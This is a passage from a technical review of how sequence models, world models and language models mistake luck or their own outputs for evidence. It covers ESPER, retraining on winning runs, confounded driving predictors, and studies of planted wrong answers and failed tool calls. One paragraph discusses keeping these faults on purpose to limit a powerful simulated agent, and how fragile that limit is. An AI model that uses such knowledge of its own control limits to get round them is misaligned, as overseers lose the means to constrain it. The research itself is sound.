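P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, goal achieved)

In other words, learning that a recorded run achieved the goal must not change the odds of what the environment did after each action. The goal "take the safe action" meets this condition, but a return of 100 does not, because the gamble always pays off in the runs that achieved that return.

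Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's return with an average that luck does not affect. A network first sorts the runs into clusters. Training favours clusters that help to predict the players' actions and penalises clusters that help to predict how the environment responds. ESPER then computes each cluster's average return and trains a policy conditioned on that average. In the gambling task, a cluster might hold all the runs that took the same action. The safe runs would be labelled 1, and all the runs with the first gamble would be labelled −2.5, including those where it paid off.

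Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action from recorded data. The maximum score is 1.

| Best average score | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling task | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simplified 2048 (a puzzle with random tiles) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

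In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all five million steps of data than on 5% of them. In Connect Four, against an opponent who sometimes avoided one column, ESPER scored 0.99 compared with CQL's 0.61. It is unclear how much ESPER improved on the Decision Transformer there, because the paper gives the Decision Transformer's best score as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings, so two training runs may cluster the same data differently.

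Yang and colleagues object that ESPER can blend behaviours that happen to have the same average return. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right equally well, but a policy that mixes the two may hit it. Their own method trains the policy on a richer summary of the rest of the run, z, instead of a single number. Two constraints keep luck out of this summary:

I(rₜ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and I(sₜ₊₁; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

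I is the conditional mutual information that appeared earlier among the remedies for copying. Given the history, state and action, z must carry no further information about the next reward or the next state, so it can describe the player's later actions but not the dice rolls. To act, the program samples many values of z, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues proved that the policy then achieves the estimated return on average, provided that training is perfect and the recorded outcomes have the same probabilities as those in the real environment.

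On the two-armed bandit, this method came close to the best possible reward no matter how rarely the recorded players had pulled the good arm, while return conditioning did not favor either arm. On FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice, the method had little advantage when the recorded player was fairly good. When 70% of the recorded moves were random, the Decision Transformer did barely better than plain cloning, while the new method still performed reasonably well. Like return conditioning, the new method cannot join parts of different runs.

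Neither remedy deals with self-delusion. Both learn the odds of each outcome from the records, so they need records of what happens when an uninformed agent acts. In the records of the prize-or-frog problem, every opened box holds a prize, so neither remedy has any luck to remove.

### Good first moves that weak players waste

Success in the records also depends on who was playing. In a game that Douglas and colleagues devised, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

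Suppose a model learns from players who pick every card at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to play two more, so a first diamond wins a quarter of the time and a first heart wins half the time. The share of winners who started with a diamond is

P(first diamond | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

After playing a diamond first, a policy conditioned on winning always plays two more, because no other continuation ever won. It would therefore win every time it started with a diamond. But it starts with one only a third of the time, because its estimate of that card's value reflects how random players continued.

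Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence: the policy chooses as though a less competent player will make its later moves. To define it, let G(π) be the policy that results from conditioning π on its own success, so that G(π)(a | s) = P_π(a | s, win). The incoherence of π is the relative entropy between the two policies, summed over all states:

κ(π) = Σₛ KL(G(π)(a | s) ‖ π(a | s))

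It is zero when conditioning on success no longer changes the policy.

The remedy is to run the policy, keep the winning runs, and train the next policy on them. After the first round of conditioning, starting with a diamond always wins and starting with a heart wins half the time, so each later retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

| Policy | Probability of a first diamond | Probability of winning |
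|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues proved that, with repeated retraining, the policy converges to an optimal one and its incoherence goes to zero. The theorem covers tasks with a finite number of steps, states and actions, in which the policy sees the full state and the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. The first policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every state, since retraining cannot introduce an action that the policy never takes. Each round of retraining must also reproduce the winning runs exactly, which real training only approximates.

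For a single decision, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by the ratio of their chances of success. In the two-armed bandit that ratio is nine, so the odds of pulling the good arm would go from 1:9 in the records to 1:1, then 9:1, then 81:1. Retraining can therefore also correct for luck, as long as success is defined as what the engineer wants. If success meant a return of exactly 100 in Yang and colleagues' example, every round would reinforce the gamble, because nothing else ever returns 100.

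### Corrected beliefs and better play

Retraining a policy on its own runs, like counterfactual teaching, should correct the policy's self-delusion, because the new records show how often an action works for a player who has to guess the hidden fact. This requires no expert, but it requires real outcomes, with the hidden fact redrawn for each run.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The first ten settings of the code are always the same, and the last five change from game to game. The recorded experts know the whole code and flip only the switches that are set wrong. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the first ten settings but has to guess the rest. It also learns that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping.

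The delusion measure is the relative entropy between the model's predicted probability that the lock will now open and the correct probability. A model certain of success when the real chance was one in four would score ln 4, about 1.386.

| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own games with failures marked | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
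| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the delusion but hardly improved the play. A policy that allows for its guess being wrong still needs a way to choose what to try next, and the experts never had a reason to search. If the policy keeps their habit of flipping each switch at most once, it tests the starting setting of the last five switches and one more after each flip. That is at most six of the 32 possible settings, while a player who kept flipping could eventually try them all. The policy can then open no more than 18.75% of the locks, and both versions were already close to that limit.

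An engineer should therefore measure beliefs and performance separately. Correcting a mistaken belief can still be useful, despite the padlock result. In the five-armed bandit, the belief determines which arm the learner pulls next, so correcting it directly changes the reward. The belief that the lock is about to open comes too late in the padlock game to affect much.

The second experiment used tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random. The model first trained on all 255,168 possible games. Douglas and colleagues then asked it to win, recorded 10,000 games in which it moved first, retrained it on them, and repeated the process. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

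| Average score | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked to win | 0.573 | 0.333 |
| Asked to win | 0.713 | 0.615 |
| Asked to win, retrained once | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| Asked to win, retrained twice | 0.833 | 0.683 |

Retraining helped even when the model moved second, a case the new games did not include. Nearly all the gain came from the first round, and the final score is modest for a game in which a perfect player never loses.

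The measured incoherence did not fall steadily. When the model moved first, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. In the three-cards game, the first card's contribution to the incoherence also barely changes at first. It is 0.057 nats for the random players, 0.059 for the policy conditioned on winning, 0.057 after one retraining and 0.044 after two. But without a steady fall in incoherence, the tic-tac-toe experiment supports the claim about better play more than it supports the proposed explanation.

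Douglas and colleagues also raise the possibility of deliberately keeping these faults to limit what a powerful simulated agent can do. Their results suggest this limit would be fragile, since a developer could remove much of it by training the model further on its own runs.

A model doing in-context reinforcement learning improves during a run by reading its earlier actions and rewards, without changing its weights. It has the same protection as the bandit transformer described earlier only if its training histories came from players without hidden knowledge.

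### World models that read actions as clues

A world model predicts what will follow an action, so an agent can compare plans before acting. If the model learns from someone's recorded behaviour, it can make the same mistake as a cloned policy and predict what usually followed the action when that person chose it.

Rezende and colleagues found this fault in partial models, which leave out some of what the agent will see because predicting whole camera images is slow. Suppose a car approaches a traffic light that is green half the time. Driving on brings a reward of 1 if the light is green and −10 if it is red, and waiting brings 0. The recorded driver nearly always obeyed the light, so it was green in 95% of the cases where the driver went on. A model that sees only the planned action learns

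average reward after "go" = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45

A planner that commits to "go" before it can see the light would actually get

average reward of do("go") = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5

The model has read the action as a clue to the colour of the light.

Rezende and colleagues propose a family of partial models that are fast and causally correct without modelling the whole image. In the traffic example, the model would only have to predict the colour of the light and use it when predicting the reward, because the colour accounts for the driver's choice. A planner could then also consider the sensible plan of going if the light is green.

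Recent work recognises the distinction but often assumes the problem does not arise. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states that a model of outcomes given recorded actions is a model of interventions only if the data contain enough variety of actions and a causal argument rules out confounding. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), which studies planning with video models, assumes the standard conditions under which the two models are equal. An engineer would have to check those conditions for each dataset.

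A lack of variety in the recorded actions causes a different fault. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that if the recorded agent almost always did the same thing in a given situation, a model can predict what comes next without using the action. When a planner tries an unusual action, the model then predicts the usual outcome. Correcting this requires examples of other actions in the same situations, while a confounded model needs either the missing information or actions chosen without it.

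### Other drivers who seem certain to give way

Planning in traffic depends on how others will respond. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) addresses questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Its model predicts another road user's path given the full future path of one's own car. Researchers can train such a model on ordinary recordings, which contain both paths.

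Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that relying on this prediction is risky for a planner. In the recordings, a driver who enters a roundabout boldly has usually seen the other car slowing down, so a bold entry is evidence that the other car will yield. If a robot car's planner queries the model about a bold entry of its own, the model predicts that the other car will yield, as though the other driver had learned the robot's plan in advance.

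They demonstrated this with two simulated cars, both 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot plans to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. Given this plan, the conditional prediction is that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot carried out the plan regardless of what the human did, the human sometimes failed to yield. When the human did yield, they began braking much later than predicted.

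Testing a real predictor is harder because recordings don't show what would have happened under a different plan. Tang and colleagues instead tested whether predictions respected the order of events. Another driver's actions in the first two seconds should not depend on what the robot does later. They divided a six-second plan into three two-second parts and computed each part's Shapley value, which is the average improvement in accuracy from adding that part to every combination of the others. The later parts should contribute nothing to predictions for the first two seconds.

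They applied this test to Trajectron++, a leading predictor at the time, on the nuScenes recordings. In this model, a summary of the whole plan influenced even the earliest predictions, and they compared it with a version that lacked this influence.

| | Original model | Channel removed |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of seconds 0–2 of the plan | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
| Contribution of seconds 2–4 | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
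| Contribution of seconds 4–6 | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |
| Prediction error (negative log-likelihood) | 1.61 | 1.77 |

The contributions are to the error in the predicted position at the end of the first two seconds. In the original model, each later part of the plan mattered about a third as much as the first. The values varied widely between scenes. Tang and colleagues expect the fault to show only in close interactions, which are a small share of traffic but are where a wrong prediction is most dangerous.

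The last row of the table matters to anyone choosing a predictor by its accuracy. The error was 1.86 with no plan as input, so the faulty model appears to make much better use of the plan than the corrected one. Its advantage comes from recordings in which the two drivers reacted to each other, and that advantage disappears as soon as the robot follows a plan of its own. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest that a benchmark first exclude any model whose later Shapley values are not close to zero, then compare the accuracy of the rest.

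One fix is to remove any channel that carries later parts of the plan into earlier predictions. Another is to simulate all the road users step by step and overwrite the robot's actions with its plan. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) does this by replacing one car's accelerations with constant braking for five seconds while a learned policy moves the others. *INTERACT* (2026) also builds on a model that predicts traffic step by step, and needs no retraining to account for the robot's plan.

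Step-by-step simulation can still produce self-delusion. Suppose drivers in the recordings often pulled out because another driver had waved them through, but the recordings don't show the wave. Once the simulated robot has pulled out, its move is part of the history, and the model may treat it as evidence that the other driver had waved. Hiding the plan's future steps from the model does not remove this error. Tang and colleagues call the correct order of events only a basic requirement. They add that a planner can propose manoeuvres unlike any in the data, so it also needs a way to detect plans for which the predictor is unreliable.

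Some planners still give the predictor the whole plan. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that road users act partly on what they expect the robot to do. Road users do anticipate, but they have to guess from visible cues, such as an indicator light or a car edging forward, while the predictor receives the exact plan. An engineer who uses such a planner should run the Shapley test on its predictor.

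### Optimism in current world models

Newer driving models that generate video of the road ahead can underestimate danger in general. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two of them, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage from just before real collisions, and they often generated a future without a collision.

Its explanation is that driving datasets contain almost no collisions, and that drivers usually resolve the risky situations that do occur. The models therefore learn what follows danger almost entirely from cases that ended well. This resembles a policy that learns from winning gambles, except that the cases were selected when people gathered the data instead of when someone requested a return. It is not necessarily self-delusion, because a model trained on so few collisions might fail to generate one even if nothing were hidden from it.

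The proposed remedy is a world model trained on a roughly equal mix of routine driving and real accident videos, with extra weight on the parts of the image that show other road users. It predicted collisions more faithfully and kept a fairly low rate of false alarms on routine driving. The test included 50 uneventful clips from the same source as the accident videos, to check that the model did not predict a crash whenever footage looked similar. In 200 difficult scenes where two driving policies disagreed and only one succeeded, the model picked the better plan more reliably than Vista did. The accident videos correct the shortage of bad outcomes, but they do not rule out confounding, because the drivers could see things a front camera misses.

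Training examples of bad outcomes can also come from generated accidents. According to *SafeDriveVLA* (2026), the AD-R1 system trains a world model on synthetic dangerous outcomes so that the model evaluates plans less optimistically. *SafeDriveVLA* uses its own world model only to aid decisions, on the grounds that a forecast conditioned on an action does not by itself establish what the action would cause.

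*MiraBench* (2026) offers a simple test for robot world models. The model generates one video for a normal action and another for an altered action that should make the task fail, such as closing the gripper beside the object. If both videos show the same result, the model has not responded to the change. A vision-language model compares the videos, and the majority of seven votes decides. The test detects optimism but not its cause, since a confounded model and a model that ignores actions could both show the robot succeeding.

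Driving models can also make the opposite error, treating the robot's action as having no effect on others, whereas the predictors that Tang and colleagues criticise exaggerate its effect. In the original version of OmniDreams, a driving world model that *BirdDreams* (2026) examines, the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does. A car that yielded in the recording will yield again, even if the simulated car now stops. To make the other cars react, *BirdDreams* retrained the model without their recorded movements as an input, so that it had to predict how they would behave. The same opening scene can then lead to a collision in one generated video and not in another, so a planner has to generate several futures for each plan to judge the risk.

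## Language models that build on their own mistakes

A language model acts by writing, and each word it writes becomes part of the text it uses to choose the next one. Its training text came mostly from people who knew things they did not write down. When the model guesses such a fact, it then treats the guess as an informed writer's statement. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about a research paper without information about who wrote it, and picks the name Maxwell at random. Its context then contains the claim that Maxwell is the author, which the model may go on to defend.

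### A guess that turns into evidence

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined conversation. A customer asks a fast-food restaurant's AI what is on the menu, and it answers cheeseburgers. The customer tells it that the answer is tacos, and it agrees. When the customer repeats the question, it answers cheeseburgers again. They argue that the AI has counted its own first answer as evidence about the menu.

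Their analysis follows Ortega and Braun's statistician example, with words in place of numbers. If the model conditions on a word it wrote itself, its beliefs include an extra factor, the probability that an informed writer would have chosen that word.

Some invented numbers show how much this factor can matter. Suppose the model gives Maxwell a 20% chance of being the author, and writers in its training text name Maxwell 95% of the time when he is the author and 1% of the time when he is not. The model therefore writes "Maxwell" about 20% of the time, which is reasonable. It then treats the name it wrote as evidence. The weights become 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for Maxwell and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for everyone else, so its probability for Maxwell rises to 96%. If the user then expresses a doubt that is four times as likely when Maxwell is the wrong name, that probability falls only to 86%. A model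 that treated its guess as an intervention would have stayed at 20% after writing the name and dropped to 6% after the doubt.

The error is small if the rest of the text makes the answer clear, for example by including the paper's title page. It is largest when the text is ambiguous and the model cannot look anything up.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model should treat a word it wrote and the same word from a user as different symbols, and should learn how to interpret both. This makes the learning problem larger. A two-word vocabulary allows eight three-word texts, but 64 when the model also tracks who wrote each word.

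Chat software already marks which turns are the user's and which are the model's, but the marks alone do not solve the problem. Developers train chat models on example answers whose authors usually knew what they were talking about, so a model can learn that text in its own turns is especially reliable. To learn otherwise, it would have to train on turns that contain its own guesses.

Muru Zhang and colleagues named this pattern in 2023, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. As Tsui (2025) recounts in *Self-Correction Bench*, they showed that after a model states something false, what it writes next is often consistent with the false statement.

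Self-delusion would produce snowballing, but so could two other causes. Language models tend to copy patterns from their context, whether or not those patterns are true. Their training text may also contain too few examples of writers noticing and correcting a mistake partway through. Which cause is responsible matters to an engineer, because rewording the context should help if the model is copying, while more examples of correction should help if the training text has too few.

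### Long tasks with errors in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of earlier errors with a task that requires no guessing. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives one word and adds its number to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, which has 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

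Errors add up over a long task, so this figure alone proves little. A model that was right 95.5% of the time at every turn would do about as badly. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the model's earlier answers and controlled how many were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level because of the text's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose.

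Larger models were more accurate over many turns but no better at handling earlier errors. With a correct history, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, but they became less accurate as more errors were planted in the history.

Self-delusion about a hidden fact does not explain this result well, because the dictionary is in the prompt and nothing relevant is hidden. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the total changed by the right amount. A model that believed a wrong total but added the next number correctly would still have been marked correct for that turn, so the errors they counted were new mistakes. They suggest that a model conditions on its past behaviour and drifts towards "a personality that makes errors". This explanation is closer to the incoherence that Douglas and colleagues describe, in which a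 policy uses its own earlier moves to infer how competent the player is.

The same problem may affect agents in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this pattern. They caution that these judgements are subjective.

### Repeating a planted answer

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues found that models also repeat particular mistakes. The researchers inserted wrong answers into a conversation as though the model had given them in earlier turns, and the simulated user never objected. After five such turns, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems fell by an average of 36%. On questions about shapes and space, earlier wrong answers reduced accuracy by an average of 37%.

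They tested seven smaller models on difficult four-option science questions, choosing the planted answer at random from the wrong options. If the planted answer had no effect, about a third of the models' wrong answers would match it. Depending on the model, between 45% and 87% matched after two planted turns, and between 75% and 99% after ten. The planted answers were not mistakes the models were especially prone to. A model's earlier performance on a question was also a poor predictor of how much the planted answer would hurt it.

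Models repeated harmless answers too. Without an example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs in 50 attempts at each of three coding problems. After seeing the same correct solution in five earlier turns, it wrote the same program in all 50 attempts at each problem. On controversial claims, models that had almost always taken one side switched in 28% of their answers when they seemed to have taken the other side in an earlier answer.

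A writer who has used one approach or taken one side usually sticks to it, so a good predictor of text will do the same. This may explain why a model prefers one correct program over another, which a mistaken belief about the world cannot explain. The model is like the robot that begins to reach for a cup's handle and carries on. Sticking with the first choice is harmless as long as every option works, but it does harm when the first answer was wrong.

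### The same error from the user and from the model

Tsui tested whether it matters who made the mistake. The benchmark places an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and then lets the model continue. In one example, a model corrected a user who had written that 1 + 1 is 3. When the same answer stood in its own reply, it ended its turn without comment. Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

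blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when the errors are its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The errors ranged from slips in trivial questions to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

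Self-delusion would produce this result if models have learned to treat their own turns as reliable. But the two conditions differ in the error's position as well as its authorship. The user's error is in a finished message, before the model starts its reply, whereas the model's own error is in the middle of a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of authorship and position. Nam and colleagues' results suggest that position matters, because their planted errors were in the model's own finished turns and did no more harm than a user's suggestion. On coding, five wrong answers in the model's own turns reduced its accuracy by 36%, while one wrong suggestion from the user reduced it by 45%.

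Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. Words such as "Wait" and "However" often introduce a correction, and the median example in five ordinary datasets for training chat models contained none of them. In two datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models could often find the mistake but rarely began checking for it on their own.

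A shortage of corrections in the training data can itself contribute to self-delusion. If example answers almost never contain mistakes, a statement's appearance in an answer is strong evidence that it is true, just as a pull by a very accurate bandit expert is strong evidence about the best arm. Examples of writers making and fixing mistakes weaken this evidence, but they also show the model what a correction looks like. If training on them helps, the improvement alone does not establish which effect is responsible.

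The blind spot is also weak evidence of how often a model could fix its own mistakes in practice, because the models did not make most of the errors themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models had the knowledge to catch those errors but had not caught them as their own. For the rest, the test cannot show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

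### Agents that repeat a call they just saw fail

An agent uses a software tool by writing a command, known as a call, and reading the reply. If the call fails, the surrounding program normally adds the call and the error message to the transcript and lets the agent try again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether adding them makes the agent less likely to repeat the failed call. The experiments used six small models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

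The measure is the change in the log probability of writing the failed call again. Gumaan splits it into two parts by swapping the error message for a neutral acknowledgement that reports neither success nor failure:

effect of the words = ln P(call | call and neutral reply) − ln P(call | no attempt yet)

effect of the message = ln P(call | call and error message) − ln P(call | call and neutral reply)

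The sum of the two is the full effect of recording the failure. If agents learned from failures as intended, it would be negative.

The effect was positive for every model. In a simulated office with 12 tools, recording a failed call raised the log probability of repeating it by 17.4 nats on average. This is about 1.03 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), which multiplies each token's probability by about 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Because the correct call shares most of its words with the failed one, it also became more likely, but by much less.

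The words of the call accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%. The error message added 2.8 nats in the wrong direction, though Gumaan attributes part of this to the message's length. On a second task, repairing short programs, the error message made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the effect of the words was typically about 61 times as large.

This experiment separates copying from self-delusion better than the others. An agent that mistook its own call for an informed expert's would become more confident in the call after a neutral reply, which fits the first part of the result, but less confident after reading that the call had failed. In the five-armed bandit, a wrong belief survived because the feedback was unreliable. Here the same call fails every time, so the error message should outweigh any evidence the agent takes from having made the call. The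 error message did not have this effect, which points to copying.

The agent became more likely to repeat a failed call with each failure it was shown. Showing two failures of the same call instead of one added 3.3 nats, and showing three added 4.0. Error messages that quoted the failed call added 0.7 nats, while longer messages that explained the correct usage made no measurable difference.

These models are tiny by current standards. SmolLM2 was the only family tested at more than one size. Its larger models showed a weaker effect because they copied less, not because they used the error message better. In Gumaan's fitted trend, the effect would reach zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan does not treat the figure as a forecast.

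None of these studies isolates self-delusion in a large language model as clearly as the padlock experiment did in a small transformer. A test would need a fact the model cannot know and a later question that depends on that fact without repeating its words. For example, after the model guesses that Maxwell wrote the paper, the experimenter could ask which university the author belongs to. Just copying the name would not make the model more confident in its answer. The experimenter could then repeat the test after telling the model that the name was drawn at random. If the guess made the model more confident in the first test but not in the second, the model had been treating its guess as evidence.

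### Reasoning before answering

Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed the problem on their task. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Asking other models to write out their steps did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning may have trained the Qwen3 models to get answers right rather than to continue the text plausibly. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

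Reasoning protects much less when the model has to read a wrong solution closely. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect drafts and told them to check each one before solving the problem. The table shows the average results on difficult problems from four mathematics competitions.

| Share of answers correct | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
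|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

Stating in the prompt that the draft was wrong did not restore the lost accuracy. Cheng and colleagues studied this more closely in the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be written as a tree, so they could count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. After seeing a wrong draft, models produced solutions closer to it than those they produced without it, even when the prompt labelled the draft wrong. A model that treats a draft as wrong has no reason to treat it as an expert's work, so the models again seem to be copying, this time a line of reasoning.

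The strongest models lost only one to three percentage points, but the drafts came from weaker open models, and GPT-5 may recognise those models' mistakes more easily than its own. Cheng and colleagues tested repeated self-revision on GPT-OSS-20B, one of the most affected models. Its accuracy fell over successive revisions, while majority voting became more accurate as the number of independent attempts grew. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so an engineer should compare the accuracy of the model in question from a clean start, after someone else's wrong draft, and after its own.

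### Removing or rewording earlier attempts

If the earlier text is causing the mistakes, an engineer can change what the model reads. When Sinha and colleagues gave the model only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. This approach suits a running total, where only the latest value matters, but not a task that depends on something said much earlier.

In a conversation, the hidden fact is often what the user wants. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how each reply contains the assistant's interpretation of the task at that moment. The user's later messages may contradict this interpretation, but it stays in the context and pulls new replies back towards it. The paper writes the result as an inequality, which holds on average:

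P(correct | user's messages, assistant's replies) < P(correct | user's messages)

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filtering on real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. In one conversation, a user asked for code to analyse data with one method and later asked for a different method. When the model could see its first reply, it carried over a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code.

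Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better responses than keeping the full text, as judged by GPT-5. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, because users sometimes refer to what the assistant wrote. About 36% of the later messages made sense without the history. Most replies in these histories came from the recorded conversations, not from the models under test. When Huang and colleagues used the models' own replies instead, leaving them out often worked about as well as keeping them.

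Gumaan compared several ways of handling an agent's failed call. A model with half a billion parameters attempted 24 tasks in the simulated office, always choosing its most probable next token.

| After a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one exactly | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also instruct the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
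| Delete the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Replace it with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keep it, but block the exact call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Describe the failure and block the exact call | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the attempt was worst because it restored the context that had produced the failed call. Given the same context, a model that always picks the most probable token writes the same call again. Random sampling would weaken this effect. In a conversation, the user's new message changes the context, which helps explain why omitting old replies did not cause the same problem in Huang and colleagues' tests.

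Describing the failure and blocking the call both reduced repetition, but neither helped the agent solve more tasks. Many of its other failures came from writing prose where the program expected a call. The instruction increased the number of tasks solved, but its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the experiment used only 24 tasks and one very small model, its results are a better guide to what causes repetition than to which method a large agent needs.

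Instructing models to check their earlier work has had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at each turn, Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### Training on inserted errors and on the model's own

Supervised training on examples of correction would take less compute than reinforcement learning. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried it on four-digit multiplication and small sudoku puzzles in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the worked solutions and followed each with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the admissions and corrections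 but not the errors.

The models learned to recognise inserted errors, but they recognised natural ones far less often. The natural errors came from the same base models after training on correct solutions only. On multiplication, Google's gemma-3 recognised 83% of inserted errors and 20% of natural ones. On sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 noticed 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, while it corrected 99% of inserted ones. The training raised overall accuracy on multiplication by less than five percentage points. On sudoku it added about ten points for two models and nothing for the third.

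Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the context in which each error occurs, not to a poor choice of inserted errors. For multiplication, they drew 10,000 inserted errors for each of 100 natural ones, and the exact natural error was among them at least 95% of the time. A model can catch an inserted error by redoing the step, if it would have got that step right. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation is wrong, so redoing it gives the same answer. When the models wrote that they had made a mistake but failed to fix it, they almost always repeated the same wrong step.

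Tsui's training experiment appears to contradict this. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. But Tsui measured that reduction on errors the model had not made itself, and Wu and colleagues' models also did well on such errors. A small blind spot also does not guarantee resistance to wrong drafts. A version of the same Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 had a much smaller blind spot than the original, but in Cheng and colleagues' tests, one wrong draft still cut its score on the Game of 24 from 35.3% to 5.4%.

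Nam and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers to questions that followed planted wrong answers. They compared these models with ones that had the usual training on questions without planted errors. The table gives accuracy after three planted wrong answers, averaged over three tests of logical reasoning and three of social reasoning.

| | No extra training | Usual reinforcement learning | With planted errors |
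|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, logical | 22.2% | 28.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, social | 15.4% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, logical | 40.2% | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, social | 42.6% | 46.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, logical | 58.8% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, social | 45.8% | 47.3% | 65.2% |

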